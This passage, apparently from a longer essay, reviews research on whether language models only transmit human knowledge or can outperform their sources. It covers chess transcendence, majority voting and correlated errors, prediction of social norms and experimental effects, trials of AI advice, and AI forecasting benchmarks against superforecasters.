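In *Imitation versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish transmission, which passes on what others think whether or not it is true, from truth-seeking, which tests ideas against the world and revises them. They argue that language models engage in transmission. In one test, people had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve and could choose a coffee lid (which people associate with cups), a plant pot (which would work) or a succulent (which would not help). Across a series of such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. Language models were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at finding a substitute that worked.

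In another test, four-year-olds tried blocks on a machine and worked out which ones made it light up. Models given written descriptions of the children's trials struggled to draw the right conclusions. Both tests used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The broader claim does not depend on those scores. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They argue that making these models larger will not turn them into intelligent agents, although they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not seek the truth.

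Later results count heavily against the view that large models only transmit. By 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers had checked the proofs step by step. No person had written those proofs, so the systems could not have copied them. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a proof checker provides a test of truth that text does not. That would preserve the distinction between transmission and truth-seeking, but they would have to concede that a system built on a large model can do both. A model may also produce new ideas about a negotiation, perhaps by combining knowledge from more fields than any one person knows, but it has no comparable checker to separate the good ideas from the bad.

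### Four conditions

The research on human culture and on machine imitation suggests that copying can replace a learner's own trial and error when four conditions hold:

1. Someone once had feedback. Generations of healthy and sick families shaped the manioc procedure. Diplomats have often learned what gives offence, but nobody has learned from experience how to end a nuclear war between great powers, and on that subject a model can inherit only opinions and reasoning.
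2. Success was selected for. Behaviour that worked has to be more likely to reach the copier than behaviour that failed. Publishers often choose memoirs because the author is famous, which is a weak sign that the author was right, though averaging over many writers can remove some of their separate mistakes.
3. The relevant cues reached the text. An ambassador may have concluded that a minister was bluffing from a tone of voice that no memoir describes. A model can learn from the memoir that ministers sometimes bluff, but not how to recognise when one is doing it.
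4. The world has not changed since. Advice on bargaining with a government can stay in print long after that government has fallen. Pretraining does not automatically discount old text as discountmachine discounted old payoffs, so a model has to learn from later writers what has changed.

Police negotiation with hostage-takers probably meets these conditions fairly well. Negotiators usually learn within days how an incident ended, and police forces have good reason to teach what worked. Recordings can preserve much of what both sides said, and frightened people behave much as they did a generation ago.

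## How an imitator can outdo the people it copies

Even if a field's writing met all four conditions, one might expect a model that copies it to be no better than the best writer. But an imitator can outperform every source it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this effect its name and a definition. They imagine k experts, f₁ to f_k, who answer questions and earn a reward for each answer, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. An imitator f̂ achieves transcendence if

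R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

which means that it does better on average than the best single expert. It need not beat the best expert on each question.

### The chess experiment

The makers of the chess program Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), noticed this effect before it had a name. They trained nine networks to predict human moves, one for each skill level from a rating of 1100 to 1900. (A chess rating rises as a player wins, and rises more for beating strong opponents.) Each network played better than the people it had learned from. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the 1100 network reached 1487 in fast games on the website Lichess. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing against it to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out. Maia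 still made many human blunders. When a person made a terrible move, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the committee idea by limiting how good the sources could be. From about a billion Lichess games, they kept only those by players below a maximum rating, and trained separate models with limits of 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict how games written as strings of characters would continue, without being given a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at several sampling temperatures.

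Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. If a model gives option y the probability p(y), then at temperature τ it picks y with a probability proportional to p(y)^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. As τ falls, the model picks the most likely option more often, and near zero it picks that option almost every time.

The temperatures in the experiment ranged from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher than an opponent takes about 93% of the points in a match, so the model with the 1000 limit would have easily beaten anyone it had learned from. It exceeded its limit only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a few positions where a low temperature kept the model from blundering.

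The model trained on games with a rating limit of 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They support this with the finding that players' choices in the same position varied least in the games with the highest limit. They could measure this only in positions that came up more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three datasets.

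### Low temperature as a majority vote

Zhang and colleagues also proved that an imitator cannot achieve transcendence at τ = 1 if the experts all answer each question equally often. A perfect imitator then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. Its average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ), which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

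Sampling at a low temperature τ can make a model play better than the people it imitates. Suppose that in some chess position, two players each find the best move 40% of the time, but one otherwise loses a rook and the other loses the queen. A model that imitates both equally gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. At τ = 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At τ = 0.5 this rises to 47%, at τ = 0.1 to 90%, and at τ = 0.001 to practically 100%.

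In effect, the players vote and the model plays the move with the most votes. The best move gets the most votes even though neither player usually finds it, because they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They caution that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that no human expert could.

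### Three routes to transcendence

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. Cunningham (2023) had described much the same three routes under other names in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. To find out what each route requires of the training text, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, and a language model trained on the paragraphs had to complete statements of fact about it. Because the world was invented, the model could not have learned the answers in its earlier training.

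Denoising needs experts who write about the same things and make independent errors. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20% at temperature 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer and the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones, so the correct answer was the most common.

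Real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it, and then a vote may fail. Skill selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence by this route requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is how well a answers question x, and g(a|x) is the share of the text on x that a wrote. On the whole, the better expert on a question must also be the one who wrote more about it.

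For example, a lawyer might answer 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor the reverse. If half the questions are legal and half medical, each of them is right 70% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, an imitator at τ = 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time in each field, and beats both without any vote. If each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, the imitator is right only 58% of the time.

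In the invented world, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together teach a model nearly all of them, provided there were enough experts and they kept to their own areas. The model became less accurate as the experts went outside them. Cunningham points out that the same mechanism makes a language model answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. He suspects that on conspiracy theories and partisan politics, the people who write most are the least accurate.

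Skill generalization produces answers that no source knew. One simulated expert might know who wrote a certain film and another which award that writer won, but neither could say which award the film's writer had won. A model could memorise each combined fact separately, or it could store the single facts once and learn to chain them. Chaining is the simpler solution once the combined facts in the text outnumber the single facts by a fixed margin, which accounts for the added complexity of chaining itself. A learner that prefers simple solutions should then chain, which also works for combinations that nobody has made. The training text therefore needs plenty of examples of experts combining facts within their own areas.

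Abreu and colleagues gave a model 80,000 such examples. It answered 34% of the questions that needed facts from two different experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varied phrasing raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as the writer's name, raised it to over 60%, because each step then needed only one expert's knowledge. The invented world contained well under 80,000 single facts, so the argument from simplicity seems to describe an ideal learner better than it describes this model.

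Cunningham adds that an imitator can outdo people by using their tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good text that they could not have written, so a model that has learned their judgments can look for texts they would rate highly. He cites an experiment in which people preferred such a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted.

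By learning to predict text that depends on facts, a model could also discover something that none of its sources contain, even in part. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s but never found the laws that govern the planets. A model could predict his journal better by working out those laws, though the same page mentions studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. There is no comparable record of regular observations in foreign policy.

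### What averaging leaves behind

For judgments that reality rarely tests, much therefore depends on denoising, and on how far people's errors are independent. Suppose that n analysts each estimate what percentage of a parliament will vote for a treaty. Each analyst's error has variance s², and the errors of any two analysts have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

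[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero but r stays the same. When r is positive, we can treat each analyst's error as the sum of a part that all the analysts share, with variance r s², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging reduces only the individual parts.

Suppose s is 10 percentage points and n is 100. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1 point. If r is 0.2, a fairly weak correlation for people who read the same newspapers, the standard deviation is √20.8, or about 4.6 points. A million analysts would only bring it down to 4.5. The average of the hundred analysts is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is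 equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula describes how the analysts' errors vary and leaves out any bias they share. If they all tend to overestimate support for treaties by 5 points, their average does too, no matter how many analysts there are.

### When the vote makes things worse

The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, but a vote between separate answers can be much less accurate than a typical source. Suppose that 55% of sources make the same mistake about a question and 45% are right. At τ = 1, an imitator that cannot tell the sources apart is right 45% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it is right 40% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 only 12%. As τ approaches zero, its accuracy falls to zero. More text of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of the majority view more precise.

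The correct answer won with 20% of the vote in the invented world, but here it loses with 45%. The outcome depends on how much the people who are wrong agree with each other.

Researchers have measured this reversal in self-consistency, a common technique in which a language model answers the same question many times and returns its most frequent answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested it with two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Choosing the most frequent of 64 answers made a correct result less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and on 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the technique helped a great deal on a few questions.

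Better reasoning can make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting helped about as much as before, relative to the room left for improvement. This resembles the chess result, where better players made fewer mistakes but there was less variety among them for voting to draw on.

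Training might also favour true answers by itself, before any vote. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and all the possible wrong solutions together the other 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the figure was 49%. When the models wrote their own answers to test problems, those trained with random errors got 53% right, and those trained with the false rule got 36% right.

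Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, though the smallest ones showed no preference for the truth even when errors were random. Models did show some preference for the truth over another false rule, which corrupted only one step of the solution, so consistency is not the whole explanation. All these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how far the result applies to large ones. But it suggests that training can remove some mistakes that follow no pattern, while mistakes that a model can learn as a rule mostly remain.

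### Shared mistakes in low-feedback domains

A model that learns from hundreds of diplomats can average away one ambassador's grudge and another's excessive faith in a particular minister, but not a consensus error, which is a mistake that most experts in a field share. If everyone in a chess club plays the same unsound opening, losses to other clubs will eventually break the habit. Diplomats have no equally reliable check on a doctrine that most of them learned from the same teachers and the same few famous crises.

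Selection could help if the people who are right are recognisable. In the earlier example of columns and specialist reports, a model that continued a report would usually give the true answer, even though most texts gave the false one. But someone has to know that the reports are the better source, and in a low-feedback domain there are few results to show this. A model asked to answer as an expert in such a domain will tend to give the majority view of people who write like experts.

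Generalization is more promising because it can work even if no one believed the right answer. One writer may have explained that a minister's coalition depends on a farmers' party, and another that a proposed tariff cut would ruin that party's voters. A model that has read both could conclude that the minister will refuse the cut, even if every published commentator expects agreement. But as with a model's other new ideas about a negotiation, there would be no checker to separate the sound conclusions from the rest.

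## Social judgment: where human opinion is itself the answer

If most diplomats are wrong about deterrence, a model that learns the majority view will be wrong too. But if most people in a country think it rude to take a phone call in church, then it is rude there, and there is no further fact for the majority to have missed. On a question like this, human text is close to direct evidence, because the people who write it are the people whose opinion settles the matter. (Whether the norm is a good one is another question.)

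In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) regard the content of norms as largely arbitrary, since societies with opposite norms can work equally well. In their account, other people's reactions, from a frown to a prison sentence, keep a norm in place. They also suggest that people choose how to behave much as a language model continues a text, by working out what a person like them does in a situation like this. But text is probably a poorer guide to norms that are hard to put into words, such as how far apart to stand in conversation.

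Social judgment also includes predicting what people will do and treating a particular person well over months or years. Every economist could be wrong about how shoppers will respond to a discount, and advice that sounds wise to everyone can still ruin a friend's marriage. Opinion is only indirect evidence in both cases, though a shop learns within a week how shoppers responded.

### What people find appropriate

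*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict what Americans find appropriate. The researchers paired each of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, crying and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, giving 555 scenarios. In a 2023 survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating for each scenario, then averaged its answers.

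GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and each of the 555 participants was further than that from the group's average. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the model's estimates were also compared after rounding, and two participants then did better than it. Strimling and colleagues repeated the test with three models from later in 2025. With rounding, Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to the average than 96.0% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro closer than 98.7%.

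GPT-4.5 still made some large mistakes. These were the seven largest:

| Scenario | Participants' average | GPT-4.5's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 |
| Reading on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 7.64 |
| Running in one's own room | 5.15 | 8.03 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 |
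| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 |

Strimling and colleagues tentatively explain some of these mistakes. People probably took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while the model may have interpreted it as reading a novel. The model may have overrated kissing in a cinema because films and books often show it but rarely show anyone nearby being annoyed. It may have underrated mumbling there because "mumble" is usually an unflattering word, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Some of the mistakes were peculiar to GPT-4.5 (Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right about waving), but all four models overrated kissing and underrated mumbling, and their errors were correlated in general. The survey is older than the models, so its results could have been in their training text, but a model that had memorised them would hardly have made mistakes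 this large.

The comparison with participants favored the models, because the models estimated the group's average while each participant gave a personal rating. A participant who knew exactly what everyone else thought, and disagreed, would count as inaccurate. The average for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 and came from about 40 ratings, so single ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical one would be about 1.6 points from the average, and the average of six people's ratings would be about 0.7 points away. GPT-4.5 beat every individual, but by this rough estimate it did about as well as the average of six people's ratings.

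Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because people rating appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is, more than their own preference. If so, participants were estimating the same thing as the model, and the spread in their ratings is mostly error. This is probably right in part. Someone who loves singing on buses may well admit that it is inappropriate, but someone who can't bear other people's phone calls will probably rate them more harshly than the norm requires. Asking people to guess the average too could settle the matter, but Strimling and colleagues leave that to future research. Their study is good evidence that models estimate American norms very accurately, but weak evidence that they do so better than Americans. They did not test norms from other countries, which may appear much less in the models' training data.

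### How people will respond

Social scientists run experiments to find out how people respond to a message, a payment or a rule, and the results can show that a prediction was wrong. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with a total of 119,330 participants. In a simple experiment of this kind, some people read a message and others do not, and the treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as people of various backgrounds might, with and without each treatment, and calculated the difference.

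GPT-4's predictions of 469 experimental effects correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have read. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 "megastudies" (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), but experts' pooled forecasts did no better.

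A high correlation means that a model can tell stronger treatments from weaker ones, but the predicted sizes can still be badly wrong. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size. Suppose three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but each prediction is as far off as a prediction of no effect would have been. Halving the predictions would correct a consistent exaggeration like this, but researchers would first have to compare some of them with real results. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

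Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well newer models forecast the sizes of effects, mostly in randomised trials. She gave the models the plans that economists often publish before they run a trial, and asked for a direct forecast of each effect, usually in the trial's own units, such as percentage points. To compare errors across trials, she then converted the forecasts and results to standard deviations of the outcome. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be 0.8 points.

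Most of the effects were small, so even a simple forecast would often have been close. Vivalt therefore compared the models with simple benchmarks. Always forecasting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for that average, and 0.040 for always forecasting zero. Some of Astra's error came from noise in the trials, because a trial with a limited number of people measures an effect imprecisely. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's mean squared error fell to about 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always forecasting zero.

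The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the six models. The oldest, GPT-5.1, was overconfident, at 65%.

The most obvious worry is that the models had already seen the results. Vivalt used only papers that came out after each model's training data ended, and gave the models no internet access or other tools. She also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports, and excluded papers that had any. The models had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept but recalled some from papers she had excluded, so this check could catch at least some leaks. Finally, Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that a model had forecast best, and the models still beat the average of the other papers.

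The sample may also make the models look better than they are. Vivalt's procedure drew 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 remained after matching with published results and further screening. Vivalt chose trials with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast, and compared the models with statistical benchmarks rather than human forecasters. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of social knowledge than the study of norms, because the economists' opinions could not make a forecast correct. The result also fits the conditions for successful copying. Economists have run randomised trials and written up the results for decades, so a model trained on those reports can draw on a great deal of feedback that other people collected.

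### Impersonating people and reasoning about them

Vivalt asked for forecasts directly, whereas Ashokkumar and colleagues had a model play the participants. Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong effect. Suppose a treatment raises support for a policy by 2 points. A simulation that overstates support by 10 points in both groups still gets the effect right, because the errors cancel. One that is 1 point too high in the treated group and 1 point too low in the control group looks far more realistic, but doubles the effect.

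Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in real data. They had three small models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways to influence people's climate views and behaviour. On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points, almost matching simple regressions fitted to human data, which missed by 23 to 24. But the models' errors about treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at about 9 points compared with 4. Across countries, the realism of the models' answers correlated only very weakly with the accuracy of their estimated effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

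Li and Ji then tried two ways to improve the simulations. Showing the models answers from similar respondents made individual answers more realistic but made the estimates of effects worse in eight of nine cases. Telling the models to reason through a psychological theory of how values lead to action improved the estimates in eight of nine cases, though it did not reliably make individual answers more realistic.

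The largest errors were about people's actions rather than their beliefs. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action, compared with 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. Perhaps people's writing makes them seem more consistent than they are. The models were small and already old when the study came out, so current ones may do better, but checking only whether the simulated answers look human would not show whether they do.

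Impersonation and reasoning also seem to depend on different stages of training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability various models gave to each of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Base models generally predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did. The gap was small, around a tenth of a standard deviation for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human biases a base model has learned.

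This may be compatible with Vivalt's results, in which the newest models forecast best after extensive post-training. To forecast an average effect, a model only needs to know about people's mistakes, not make them, and reasoning can help with that. Christiano's question about whether a model's useful thinking is its own or a copy of human thinking may therefore have different answers for different social tasks. Post-training also doesn't have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues found that further training on human responses made a model better at predicting people, even on new tasks.

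Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups that discussed a foreign policy crisis as equals or advised a leader. The human groups in the original experiments had shown three hawkish biases, such as thinking less of a proposal because it came from an adversary. In five of six comparisons, the effects in the simulated groups were in the same direction as those in the human groups. Chance alone would produce at least five matches about 11% of the time, and the model, GPT-4o, may have been trained on text about the original experiments, which were published in 2022. The result is promising but weak, and it concerns the biases of ordinary participants rather than the decisions of governments.

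Models are much worse at predicting individuals. Binz and colleagues found that giving models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores made almost no difference to how well they predicted that person's responses. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar failure with "digital twins", models set up to answer as a particular person would.

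How much a model can infer from a description of a person depends on the question. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measured a model's knowledge by how many real cases an ordinary statistical method needs to predict equally well. The method needed about 600 cases to match the model at predicting whether people owned their homes, but only about 20 to match it at predicting their hourly wages. A model may therefore accurately predict how Americans in general react to a pay cut but not how a particular colleague will react.

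### Treating one person well over time

A friend or counsellor has to understand one person and choose what to say over many meetings, often without finding out whether it helped. Text is a poor substitute for this experience. An advice column prints a reader's letter and the columnist's reply, but seldom what happened to the reader afterwards. A model trained on such columns learns what advice sounds like, and perhaps which advice other readers admire.

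Many evaluations also measure how much people admire a response. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular human advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness. But nobody had followed the advice, so the experts were judging how effective it looked. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

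Few studies follow people long enough to see whether the advice helped them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Tailored to you* that effects outside the conversation, such as those on users' relationships, "remain largely unexamined". In their experiment, 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. People came to feel closer to the model and find it more useful mainly through repeated contact, whether or not it had any information about them. This finding is about how people felt toward the model, and five days is too short to see what happened to their relationships.

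*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial involved 2,302 people, and participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 75% said they had followed the advice. Even for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, the figure was 60%. But their well-being had not improved more than that of people who had a casual conversation with the model.

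People were evidently willing to act on the model's advice, though there was no sign that it helped them on average. The advice may still have been good. Twenty minutes with a sensible friend might not make someone measurably happier two weeks later either, and some good advice, such as to leave a job, makes life harder at first.

Longer trials have also found little benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted AI models' internal activity to make them more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less but became more attached to them. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot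 whose language-model features had little or no effect on diet or emotional well-being. That trial took place in 2024 and had technical problems, including a period when the chatbot had no access to information about what people had eaten, so its results may not apply well to current systems.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Those who kept relying on AI companions tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The study also did not assign companion use at random, so loneliness may have led to companion use as well as resulted from it.

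Preference tuning probably doesn't help with any of this, because it rewards the answer that someone likes at the time. Developers could instead ask users weeks later how things turned out, and train models on their replies. But a user who left a job on a model's advice cannot report how staying would have gone. A randomised trial can estimate whether the advice helps people on average, but not whether leaving was right for that user.

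## Forecasting and strategy: skill that is scored late or never

Forecasting gives researchers a way to score political and economic judgment, at least on questions that resolve soon. For example, we will know by June whether a government has fallen before then, and a forecaster who has answered a few hundred such questions has a record that others can check. By contrast, nobody can tell a user how life would have gone in the job they left.

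The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign the same event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. Both forecasts rate the event as more likely than not. If it happens, the first model scores (0.55 − 1)², or about 0.20, and the second scores 0.0025. If it does not, they score about 0.30 and 0.90. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

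Forecasters do best on this measure by reporting what they believe. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. The first term comes from the event's uncertainty, and only better information can reduce it.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in past forecasting contests. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistical series (for example, whether an inflation measure will rise). The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often concern one-off events.

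*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters were clearly ahead of the best model when the benchmark appeared. A year later, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

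The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and the newer systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, but says this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares professionals and AI systems more directly. Ten professional forecasters and many AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. The score for each question is roughly 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave that outcome about 1.22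 times the probability the bots did.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson found that the professionals won on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

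Many people who comment on these results sell forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of superforecasters, objected to the institute's announcement in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the 2024 participants had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do best when they discuss questions in teams. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of an old human baseline, but Good Judgment replied in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus's professionals are not its Superforecasters, whose method depends on teamwork. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts and have the opposite interest. The objection about teams is still reasonable, and only a contest between such teams and current AI systems would settle it.

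### Copying the market

ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets AI systems see the market's price on each market question, and the superforecasters had seen prices too. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens is in effect a forecast of 70%. Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

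Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the given price every time. In August 2026 it was 70.93 on the benchmark's current scale, where constant guesses of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher than this and the superforecasters 4.67 points higher, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.93 or lower.

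Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts separately, correcting for the number of tests because some sets would look impressive by luck. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus gives these two results some weight because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

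The essay is too harsh in describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The benchmark shows a price from ten days before forecasts are due, while the test uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084). Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown. Entrants with search tools could also have looked up a newer price.

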